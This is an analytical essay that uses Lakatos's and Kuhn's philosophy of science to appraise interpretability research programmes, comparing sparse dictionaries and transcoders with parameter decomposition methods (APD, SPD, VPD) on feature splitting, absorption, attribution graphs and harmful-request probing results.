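A dictionary needs some version of the fourth premise, that networks are composed of features, to be a theory of how networks work rather than only a summary of activations. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues officially took no position on whether this is true or features are only a convenient description. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, hypothesized that features are the basic units of computation in models, much as cells are the basic units of organisms, though they called the notion of a feature fuzzy.

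### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for what happens when researchers enlarge a dictionary and one entry breaks into several narrower ones. Their dictionary of 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 entries had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one mostly responded to letters and one to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Nobody had been looking for this distinction in a one-layer model, so in this case a larger dictionary led to a new fact.

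Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of features, and that smaller dictionaries return coarser summaries of it. Under this conjecture, splitting is an expected result rather than an anomaly. The conjecture is hard to test because every real dictionary is finite, and the evidence from growing dictionaries is not encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during", and looked for a dictionary entry that was active on all twelve. They found none, and the entries became less general as the dictionary grew. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues later included splitting among the points on which they compared their weight-based method with dictionaries.

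Absorption is a related problem, in which a specific entry replaces a general one on some inputs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of an entry that is active for words that begin with "e", except "elephant". Absorption lowers the training loss by reducing the sparsity penalty. Suppose "begins with e" and "elephant" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the vector for the word "elephant" contains one unit of each. Two separate entries reconstruct the vector exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 2α. A single entry pointing along the sum of the two directions also reconstructs it exactly, but its activation is √2, so the penalty is only 1.41α. The general entry is then inactive on "elephant", so anyone who uses it to check whether the model represented the initial "e" will wrongly conclude that it did not.

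Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka dictionaries, are the main repair for absorption. The first few entries have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on, so later entries can't make up for exceptions in the early ones. Smith and colleagues judged that this small change to the loss had made substantial progress on absorption. But dictionaries create absorption, and the repair was meant to reduce it, so this is accommodation unless the nested entries also reveal something about a network that the old ones missed.

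### Better reconstruction and less agreement

Dictionaries leave out much of what is in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activation with a linear formula, so it isn't just noise. Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalized error of 21.7% for their largest transcoder of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 30 million entries.

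Part of the error comes from the penalty on the size of activations. If a vector consists of 2 units of one concept and α is 0.4, an entry with activation $a$ has the loss

$$(2-a)^2+0.4a,$$

which is smallest at $a=1.8$. The dictionary systematically underestimates how strongly concepts are present. Researchers answered with a series of new activation functions. Gated dictionaries decide separately whether an entry is active and how strongly. JumpReLU gives each entry a threshold that it has to exceed. TopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, and BatchTopK shares out that number over a batch of inputs.

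These changes improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, as intended. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who had tested dictionaries on practical tasks warned that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on them. The changes also reduced agreement between dictionaries trained from different random starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries with 131,000 entries trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the entries were shared. Dictionaries with the old penalty agreed more than those with TopK, even at the same sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms this trade-off and adds that longer training does not remove the disagreement. The older dictionaries were extremely stable but explained much less of the variance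 in the activations.

This changes how we should read an early success by Bricken and colleagues, who compared dictionaries for two separately trained transformers. They found a median correlation of 0.72 between each entry and its closest counterpart, against 0.46 for neurons, and took this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. Their dictionaries used the old penalty, so the repair that improved reconstruction also weakened this result as an argument for the fourth premise, and it had been one of the better ones.

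Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the procedure on artificial data built to satisfy the first three premises. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector from about 20 of them. The dictionaries had the right number of entries and the right sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and the nested type recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

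A defender of the hard core can fairly reply that the method failed here, not the premises. But then a dictionary's good reconstruction of a real model doesn't show that it has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B with versions in which they fixed some weights at random values or kept them close to their random starting values.

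| Measure | Ordinary dictionaries | Partly random ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random dictionaries still learned something. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so the learned part could be up to 0.6 of the direction's length. The comparison therefore shows that high scores on these four measures are weak evidence that the learned directions belong to the model, but not that ordinary dictionaries find nothing. Agreement between dictionaries trained from different random starts may be a better test, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that it sharply separates dictionaries for a trained GPT-2 from those for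 a GPT-2 with random weights.

End-to-end training addresses the error differently, by penalizing a dictionary for changing the network's final output. The dictionary can then ignore variation in the activations that doesn't affect that output. Braun, who later co-invented parameter decomposition, worked on this at Apollo Research in 2024. The method ties dictionaries more closely to the network's function, but if a dictionary preserves the output after such training, that shows only that it met its training objective.

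Other researchers add whatever the dictionary missed back into the calculation as an error node, so that the network's output stays exact. They can then change one entry without also damaging everything the dictionary failed to capture. This is a weak theoretical move, because no measurement can conflict with a description that includes "everything else" as one of its parts.

### From signals to steps

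Transcoders changed what the program could predict, because researchers can use them to follow effects from one layer to the next. Researchers record these effects in an attribution graph, which shows the entries active on a given prompt and how each affects the others and the output. They can use the graph to predict what will happen in the original model if they suppress an entry, although the transcoder's training loss doesn't measure whether such predictions are correct.

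When each layer has its own transcoder, the graphs are long and repetitive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for a prompt about Copenhagen that had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" entries in successive layers. Cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can write to many layers at once, merge such chains. They shortened the average path between the prompt and the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

The merging can also remove steps that the network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, demonstrates this in a toy model of Boolean logic whose mechanism is known. Suppose the model computes B from A, and then C from B. In a cross-layer transcoder, the entry for A can write the contributions to both B and C. The output is the same and fewer entries are active, so the sparsity penalty favors the version without the intermediate step.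 The paper also reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. This is a problem for attribution graphs, which are meant to show the intermediate steps.

The graphs also treated attention as given, showing what information a head moved between tokens but not why it attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had appeared earlier. This is true but leaves out the mechanism, which older methods had already explained. They listed the gap as a priority in March 2025. By July, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of pairs of interacting features. Like Bohr with his fixed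 nucleus, the researchers knew which simplification was false and had a plan for removing it.

### Predictions that interventions confirmed

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the program's two founding papers, includes case studies in which intervening on dictionary entries had predictable effects on a model's output. Lindsey and colleagues obtained the strongest results, using a cross-layer transcoder to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

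One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorized the answer, Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. The attribution graph contained a group of entries for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. If the model uses this intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. When the researchers switched off the Texas entries and switched on the California entries from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

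Another study examined a rhyming couplet the model had written, whose second line ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose the rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. The graph instead showed entries for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. This suggested that the model chose the rhyme in advance and wrote toward it. If so, changing the chosen word at the line break should change the ending. The researchers tried this with "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly sampled poems, and the line ended in the new word in 70% of cases. In the poem where they varied the position of the intervention, it worked only at the line break.

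In a third, more precise example, the researchers had found entries that are active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same entries were also active in some academic citations, where the volume number ended in 6 and the journal had begun publishing just after a year ending in 9. Volume 36 of such a journal appeared in 1995, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced these entries with ones for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding.

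These results are good by the standard of the five questions. They go well beyond the training objective, and in the rhyme study the graph contradicted what its users expected. The researchers settled their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of interventions, although there is no dated public record of the predictions. They also selected the cases. By their estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and planned words showed up in about half of the poems. More systematic tests gave mixed results. Across pairs of entries, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation, but the predictions were much worse for effects many layers away.

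Interventions also call for caution in general, because an edit can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe a case in which changing a direction altered a model's answer through a route the model did not normally use. This objection applies less to the rhyme result than to most, because the "rabbit" entries were active before anyone intervened and suppressing them also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

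Researchers from five organizations have since replicated and extended attribution graphs in work hosted on Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research. One of these organizations is Goodfire, the company that now develops the rival approach.

### Tests on practical tasks

If dictionaries find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks involving the model. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on the detection of harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and evaluated them on new kinds of data, including requests disguised in unfamiliar ways to get around a model's safeguards. The standard method, a linear probe, learns a single direction from labeled examples using the full activation vector. The team predicted that a classifier restricted to a few dictionary entries would do better on the new data because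 it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data, meaning it almost always ranked a harmful request above a harmless one. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training data. Classifiers using around 20 entries did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data, which the team called "the opposite of what we predicted". Retraining the dictionaries on conversations closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse when it used a dictionary's reconstruction, so the dictionaries had discarded some relevant information.

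Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks. They tested four conditions in which dictionaries should have an advantage: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts in the data distribution. On average, dictionary-based classifiers did worse than ordinary ones in all four. The researchers say they had wanted dictionaries to do better, but promising results kept disappearing when they found a stronger method for comparison.

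The DeepMind team had trained and released a large set of dictionaries, so it had good reason to want a better result. That makes its failed prediction more convincing than the same finding from a critic. But as Lakatos would expect, the failure doesn't show which assumption is false. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not have produced better classifiers. He said the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't one of the program's premises. Smith and colleagues partly agreed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the dictionaries may have missed the necessary concepts.

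The dictionaries did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking at punctuation. The team removed the flaw, which improved the linear probe, and the probe then outperformed the dictionaries. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws with simpler methods.

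After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team moved most of its effort to other work. This was a step toward the more pragmatic interpretability that some researchers now prefer.

### The program in 2026

Work on dictionaries has continued, and a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers 138 studies. They insist on separating four questions that earlier work often conflated: whether a dictionary recovers the true structure, whether its entries make sense, whether the model uses them, and whether they are useful. Their usefulness still depends heavily on which method they are compared with. In one benchmark, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same calculation applied to dictionary entries scored 42.3, though the two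 used different layers.

The largest change is in the fourth premise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a pragmatically useful decomposition, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Smith and colleagues doubt that "true concepts" exist. Marks described dictionaries as fancy clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and had never expected more of them. Others still defend the original ambition. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully, and would rather replace the assumptions about directions and superposition than stop looking for those concepts.

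For Lakatos, people who give up a premise in the hard core have left the program, even if they keep using its tools. If someone only wants to cluster activations, it is not much of a problem that different random starts produce different dictionaries, but they also have no reason to predict that a "Texas" entry marks a step in the model's reasoning. Most researchers who still make such predictions work with attribution graphs, and the program has been progressive in that area. It has been much less progressive in the long series of new activation functions.

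Sharkey and colleagues, like Goodfire, object that describing activations does not explain the mechanisms that produce them. None of the repairs to sparse autoencoders addresses this objection. Transcoders address it only partly, because their weights are not the network's own. Sharkey and several co-authors were then at Apollo Research, which published its first method for decomposing the original weights in the same month as their paper.

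## The core assumptions of parameter decomposition and whether they are new

The researchers behind parameter decomposition wrote down much of their hard core before they described a method. Braun and colleagues began their January 2025 paper by asking what properties an ideal decomposition of a network's weights would have, then introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD has had two successors, the latest being adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Four assumptions survived both revisions: a network's mechanisms are vectors in weight space, they add up to the network's weights, the network uses only a few of them on each input, and the best decomposition is the one that gives the shortest description. Bushnaq and colleagues think that key parts of VPD may need rethinking but that later versions "will continue to resemble VPD in spirit", which fits Lakatos's account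 of researchers revising other parts of a programme while keeping its hard core.

### Mechanisms as vectors that add up

All the weights of a network, written as a list, form a vector. Braun and colleagues treat a mechanism as another vector of the same length, and call each proposed mechanism a parameter component. They argue that training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weight vector, so it is natural to look for them in the same space. This space is also suitable because it includes both the full weight vector, which does everything the network does, and the zero vector, which does nothing.

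Braun and colleagues give the example of knowing that the sky is blue. A network may store this fact across many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single vector in weight space implements it. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and on no others.

This could fail if unrelated mechanisms need the same weight in full. A commenter later raised this possibility with Lee Sharkey, a co-author of all three versions of the method. Suppose a weight has the value 1, and the network needs all of it both to recall the color of the sky and to close brackets. If the sky component contains a share $a$ of this weight and the bracket component a share $b$, then $a+b=1$. Once we remove the bracket component, only $a$ is left, so recalling the color of the sky requires $a=1$. By the same reasoning $b=1$, so the shares add up to 2 instead of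 1. We can avoid this by making the shared weight a separate component that both tasks use, but then the fact about the sky no longer corresponds to a single vector. If most weights were like this, the components would be either tiny fragments or nearly the whole network.

Evidence against the assumption would be a piece of knowledge that nobody can remove by subtracting one vector without also damaging something unrelated. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no strong presuppositions about what a mechanism is, so they could accept the shared weight as a mechanism in its own right. Testing the assumption therefore requires a fixed definition of a mechanism, and the looser the definition, the weaker the test.

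The assumption that the components add up to the weights cannot be false as it stands, because one more vector can always make up the difference. VPD includes such a remainder for every weight matrix. Sharkey has argued that the sum constraint rules out missing mechanisms, since anything the method overlooks must still be in some component, even if that component is more complex than it should be. Another commenter wondered whether researchers would then end up with many components they can explain and a big one they can't. Error nodes in dictionary learning have the same weakness.

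VPD avoids this problem by assigning the remainder a causal importance of zero on every input. This turns an empty constraint into a testable one, because if the network uses the remainder, removing it damages the output and shows that the decomposition has failed. In the language model with 67 million parameters (the 67M model), removing the remainder raised the cross-entropy only from 2.71 to 2.72. A later variant, targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), makes the constraint partly empty again. To save computation, Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the mechanisms used on chosen inputs and let a large catch-all component handle the rest. The components still add up to the weights, but the sum doesn't explain how the network works on any other inputs.

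### Few components per input

Bushnaq and colleagues "take for granted" that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or not to the same degree. They call this property modularity and say that without it nobody could split a network into separable working units. They concede in a footnote that one also has to "accept philosophically" that mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Braun and colleagues hedged this point in 2025 with "if such mechanisms exist", and Goodfire hedges in the same way in its explanation of VPD.

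Researchers can build a program on an assumption they doubt without being inconsistent, because they can decide to hold it fixed without being confident of it. But the doubt deserves fuller discussion than a footnote. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field should examine the assumptions and concepts implicit in its research, and modularity is a good candidate.

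A matrix of rank 768 can always be split into 768 rank-one pieces, whatever the network has learned. In VPD, these pieces are subcomponents, which are grouped into full components. The 67M model has 24 weight matrices of rank at most 768, so 18,432 subcomponents are always enough. If the best decomposition anyone could find needed close to that many per token, this would be strong evidence against the assumption that the network is modular. VPD needs 205 per token, which is impressive if the others really make no difference.

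VPD requires a strict form of mechanistic faithfulness, in which any set of components that includes the causally important ones must reproduce the network's output. Suppose one component raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that this requirement, taken literally, is too strict. In theory, a network can use superposition to hold more circuits than it has neurons, and each idle circuit adds a little noise. For example, suppose 400 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some number, at random. Most of the noise cancels, and its typical size is 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. But removing only the circuits with negative noise leaves a total of about 200 × 0.01 = 2, ten times as much, which could change the output. The idle circuits would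 then not count as dispensable, and a good decomposition would fail the requirement.

Their remedy is to search for ablations that do damage across many inputs and ignore those that exploit the noise on a single one. They also suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it survives the ablations people would realistically want to perform. This is sensible, but it protects the assumption of modularity from being tested. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Without a threshold set in advance, supporters can dismiss a damaging ablation as unrealistic, and they can always blame a high number of components on poor training.

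### The shortest description

The remaining assumption comes from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best one. Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but that it is longer than necessary and the neurons respond to unrelated things.

In parameter decomposition, a description consists of the components themselves and, for each input, a list of the ones that matter. The 67M model has 9,972 subcomponents in use. Naming one of them takes about 13.3 bits, so a list of 205 takes about 2,700 bits per token. We could eliminate the lists by treating the whole network as one component, but that component would contain all 28 million decomposed weights. We could also shorten each list to one item by inventing a new component for every input, but then we would need as many components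 as inputs. The shortest total description lies somewhere between these extremes, and the program assumes that the components in that description correspond to the network's mechanisms.

The principle also has something to say about how finely to split components. Suppose that rounding a component's numbers, with an error of size $\delta$, does damage proportional to $\delta^2$ on every input that uses the component. If $f$ inputs use it, the total damage is proportional to $f\delta^2$. Keeping the total below a fixed limit requires $\delta$ to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt f$. Each additional bit of precision halves $\delta$, so the number of bits per weight has to grow as

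$$\tfrac12\log_2 f .$$

A component that the network uses 1,024 times as often as another therefore needs five more bits for each of its numbers. If we count a component's bits every time the network uses it, we can shorten the description by splitting a component that serves two unrelated purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more general version of this argument to motivate one term in VPD's training loss. But they say they arrived at the term largely by trial and error, so the principle did not really predict that it would help.

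Of the four assumptions, the assumption that short descriptions reveal mechanisms is the best protected from refutation. No observation can contradict a preference for short descriptions, but evidence can count against the assumption that they reveal mechanisms. The shortest decomposition of a network with known mechanisms might turn out to be wrong, or two equally short decompositions of the same network might disagree. Even then, supporters could blame the way they measured length. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the network's computation, and they call a short description of the weights it uses only a proxy for that. They also say the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a component is.

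### Two waves and a crisis

In 2025 Sharkey gave a talk at Google DeepMind that placed parameter decomposition in a history of the field, and later published a version of the talk. The history borrows from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose central idea is the paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Scientists work within a paradigm until they accumulate too many anomalies, results that the paradigm cannot account for. A crisis follows and lasts until scientists accept a new paradigm.

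Sharkey argued that interpretability already had a paradigm, although its researchers often describe the field as too young for one. In Sharkey's view, the field had inherited nearly all of its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the mind. Sharkey saw two smaller paradigms, or waves, within this inheritance. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution simply by showing that a network contained interpretable structure. They came to regard features as the basic units of networks. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things then caused a crisis, which Sharkey found curious because neuroscientists had known about such neurons for years.

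The second wave began in 2022 with Elhage and colleagues' study of superposition. Sparse dictionaries, which Sharkey had helped to introduce, soon became its main method. They had anomalies of their own, such as systematically underestimating how strongly concepts are present. By 2025 Sharkey thought this wave was in crisis too, and that Smith and colleagues' disappointing results on detecting harmful requests had been the last straw.

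Sharkey suggested that parameter decomposition might supply some elements of a third wave, but stressed that it was not one yet. The methods were not scalable or robust enough to show that they resolved the anomalies in practice. Researchers still had to run the experiments, and the field would have to reach a new consensus.

This is useful as history but weak as an appraisal. Much of Sharkey's evidence for a crisis is that researchers had become more willing to express discontent. Lakatos made the same objection to Kuhn, complaining that Kuhn had made scientific change a matter of mob psychology. Researchers may be wrong to be discouraged. Dictionary researchers published their best predictions, which came from attribution graphs, in the same year that Sharkey diagnosed the crisis, and Sharkey acknowledged that work as real progress.

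### The same idea in a different place?

In the comments, the researcher Adam Shai objected that parameter decomposition sounded similar to existing work, with weights in place of activations. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a passage where Sharkey explained what was new about the approach, and argued that the result described existing research just as well.

Sharkey defined a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, and concluded that mechanisms, rather than features, are the fundamental units of networks. This would make computations more fundamental than representations. Shai replied that dictionary learning researchers already expect a feature to do something in the network, which is why they test features by intervening on them.

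Sharkey replied that the approach keeps most of the second wave's ideas because its main purpose is to solve that wave's anomalies. Under Zahar's criterion, a theory gets no credit for novelty when it solves the problem it was built to solve. Feature splitting was one of those anomalies, so if parameter decomposition does not split features, it has solved a known problem but not confirmed a novel prediction. The result would have a stronger claim to novelty under Musgrave's criterion, since the rival program would expect splitting.

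The two cores overlap considerably. Both include the assumptions that a network's parts add up, that only a few matter at once, that there can be more parts than dimensions, and that shorter descriptions are better. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves describe dictionary learning as a search for the shortest description of a network's activations. Goodfire says that parameter decomposition implies "a direct translation into activation space". Each subcomponent reads along one direction, so a list of these directions is a kind of dictionary.

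The translation works less well in reverse. If the activations contain information that no later matrix uses, a dictionary trained to reconstruct them still needs entries for it. No subcomponent of the later matrices will correspond to those entries, and ablating the entries should leave the output unchanged. But a dictionary trained only to preserve the network's output could leave that information out, so this is more a difference between training objectives than between programs.

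Other differences go deeper:

| | Activation dictionaries | Parameter decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the parts add up to | an activation vector or a layer's output, approximately | the network's weights, exactly if one counts the remainder |
| Where the parts operate | for transcoders, in a wider replacement for the layer | in the original architecture |
| Unit of explanation | a feature | a mechanism |
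| What an unused part does | it contributes nothing to the sum | it stays in the network, but removing it makes no difference |

The change in the unit of explanation is mostly a reformulation. Calling computations more fundamental than representations gives no reason by itself to expect different measurements. The new unit also hasn't yet led to a different kind of explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues trace influences between subcomponents with attribution graphs, much as users of transcoders do. They concede that such a graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output, and that they therefore have not yet explained the computation.

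### Where the two programs disagree

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's original architecture. A replacement layer, by contrast, is wider than the original layer and may use different nonlinear functions, so it can carry out computations that the original cannot. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that its designers therefore need a fairly clear idea of what the network's computations look like before they choose the replacement. Parameter components are "just a different set of coordinates" for the weights, and every combination of them is a set of weights that the original network could have had. Researchers can therefore alter a component and put the result straight back into the network. If they have understood the component, they should be able to predict what the altered network will do. This is a demanding test, and the decomposition is not trained to pass it.

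The claim to assume less needs two qualifications. First, VPD assumes a form for its simplest pieces, since each subcomponent reads along one direction and writes along another. Recovering a more complicated mechanism requires grouping subcomponents, which Bushnaq and colleagues rarely did in their analyses. Second, VPD relies on another network to estimate the causal importance of every subcomponent from the model's activations. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list for this network imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model has, and the description length does not include them.

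This is less damaging than it sounds, because anyone can check an estimated importance by ablating the subcomponent in the original model. But the original architecture alone does not determine which parts matter on a new kind of text, so researchers depend on a large trained network to estimate this, and its estimates can be wrong.

Dictionary learning and parameter decomposition disagree most sharply about unused parts. An inactive dictionary entry contributes nothing, and the dictionary doesn't specify what would happen if the entry were active. An unused parameter component is still in the weights, and parameter decomposition requires that keeping, removing or halving it be harmless.

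Suppose part of a network copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. The vector is always (1, 0), (0, 1) or the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary does best with three entries, one for each vector, because each input then requires only one entry. If the dictionary had only the two entries along the axes, the diagonal vector would require both, and its sparsity penalty would be 1.41α instead of α.

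The same trick in weight space would use three rank-one pieces, each reading and writing along one of the three directions. On the input (1, 0), the first piece alone gives the right output. But the diagonal piece, which is supposed to be unused, reads 0.71 from this input and writes (0.5, 0.5). If we leave it on, the output becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points the wrong way. The three-piece decomposition fails, so parameter decomposition has to use two pieces, both of which are needed for the diagonal vector.

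So the two programs can divide the same operation into different numbers of parts. A larger dictionary can keep improving by adding narrower entries, while a parameter decomposition given more capacity should stop at some number of components and leave the rest unused. The charge that parameter decomposition only moves sparse decomposition from activations to weights is wrong on this point, even though the prediction concerns a problem its supporters already knew about.

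The condition on unused parts has another consequence, which concerns combining explanations. Let $S_1$ be the set of components that matter on an input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set that matters on $x_2$. If each component $\theta_i$ is harmless wherever it is unused, a network built from both sets should still give the right output on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big),$$

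and likewise for $x_2$. A decomposition with a made-up component for every input would generally fail here, because the component for $x_2$ would interfere with the output on $x_1$. If the property holds, researchers can explain single inputs and then merge the results into an account of, say, all bracket closing, and eventually of the whole network.

Successfully merging the explanations of two inputs would be close to accommodation, since VPD trains on many random combinations of unused components. It would be more impressive if researchers merged explanations of a few hundred prompts and the resulting small network then handled new prompts of the same kind. Vigouroux and Sharkey have a result in this direction. They extracted a submodel from a small transformer, and the submodel deals only with CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Bushnaq and colleagues say it remains unclear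 whether their decomposition of the 67M model is robust enough for explanations to combine in this way.

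## How the decomposition method was revised from APD to VPD

Researchers can combine explanations of separate inputs only if they can remove unused components in any combination without changing the output. Braun and colleagues stated this condition in January 2025, in an appendix to the paper that introduced APD, but APD's training did not enforce it. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, enforces it for random combinations. VPD, from May 2026, also enforces it for combinations that a search algorithm picks because they change the output a lot.

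The techniques that changed between these versions are the program's protective belt. A change can give the program new testable claims or only remove a difficulty.

### APD: full-size components and gradients

Each of APD's $C$ parameter components $P_c$ has as many entries as the network has weights. Training adjusts the components by gradient descent, in many small steps that each reduce a loss.

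Every step begins with an estimate of how much each component matters on the current inputs. The direct way to find out would be to remove components and rerun the network, but there are $2^C$ combinations to try. APD uses gradients instead, which give the rate at which each output changes when a weight changes slightly. Multiplying each weight's gradient by the component's share of that weight and adding up the results gives an estimate of what removing the component would do. A component's attribution is the typical size of this estimate over the network's $d$ outputs $f_o$:

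$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

APD then keeps the components with the largest attributions, an average of $k$ per input, and runs the network again with their sum $\kappa$ as its only weights. This selection rule is called top-k. The loss has three terms:

$$\sum_i\Big(\theta_i-\sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2+\beta\,D\big(f(x|\theta),f(x|\kappa)\big)+\alpha\sum_{c\text{ kept}}\sum_j|\lambda_{c,j}|^p$$

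The first makes the components add up to the original weights $\theta$. The second compares the original output with the output from $\kappa$, using a distance measure $D$. The third keeps the rank of each component low. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to each other, and the singular values $\lambda$ are the sizes of those pieces. The rank is the number of nonzero sizes. Gradient descent can't reduce a count directly, so APD uses a smooth substitute, which raises each size to the power $p$ and adds the results. If $p$ is ½, the sum is 2 for sizes of 4 and 0, but 2.83 for sizes of 2 and 2, so reducing it tends to concentrate a component in few pieces.

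Braun and colleagues derived this loss from description length. Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and in their scheme describing what it does takes $\alpha$ bits per unit of rank. Merging two rank-one pieces that always matter together saves the bits needed to name one of them, but merging two that sometimes matter separately means describing both when only one matters. At $\alpha=0$ the shortest description treats the whole network as one component, and at a very large $\alpha$ every component has rank one. The number of mechanisms APD finds therefore depends partly on $\alpha$, which the researchers choose.

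APD found approximately the right components in several toy networks, but it had four problems that kept it from going much further.

APD's most obvious problem was its memory use. VPD later decomposed 28 million weights. Splitting that many weights into 10,000 components with APD, where each component is as large as the full set of weights, would require storing 280 billion numbers.

The results also depended heavily on $k$. One toy network had 100 possible inputs, each present 1% of the time, so on average one was present per example and $k=1$ seemed natural. APD could then keep 256 components in a batch of 256 examples, but roughly half of all batches had more than 256 inputs present, so APD learned some components that each performed two functions. Braun and colleagues raised $k$ to 1.28, which let APD keep 328 components per batch. This was almost always enough, but the surplus led APD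 to spread some functions over several components. The researchers could find a reasonable compromise because they knew how many mechanisms each example needed, which nobody knows for a language model.

A third problem was that gradients only describe small changes. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and one component supplies the first token's entire score of 10 while the second token scores 0. The head puts 99.995% of its attention on the first token. Changing the score slightly barely affects this, so the gradient estimate of the attention shift from removing the component is about 0.0005. Actually removing it makes the scores equal and shifts attention by 0.5, about a thousand times as much.

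Finally, the penalty on singular values made the components too small, by about 10% in the toy model of superposition. For much the same reason, sparse autoencoders underestimate how strongly concepts are present, so APD had reproduced one of the anomalies that its inventors criticized in dictionary learning.

### SPD: learned importance and random masks

SPD splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one subcomponents, $W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^\top$. For a 768 by 768 matrix, each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to store, while a full-size copy takes 589,824. The 38,912 subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues later allocated to the 67M model take about 121 million numbers, roughly four times as many as the weights they describe.

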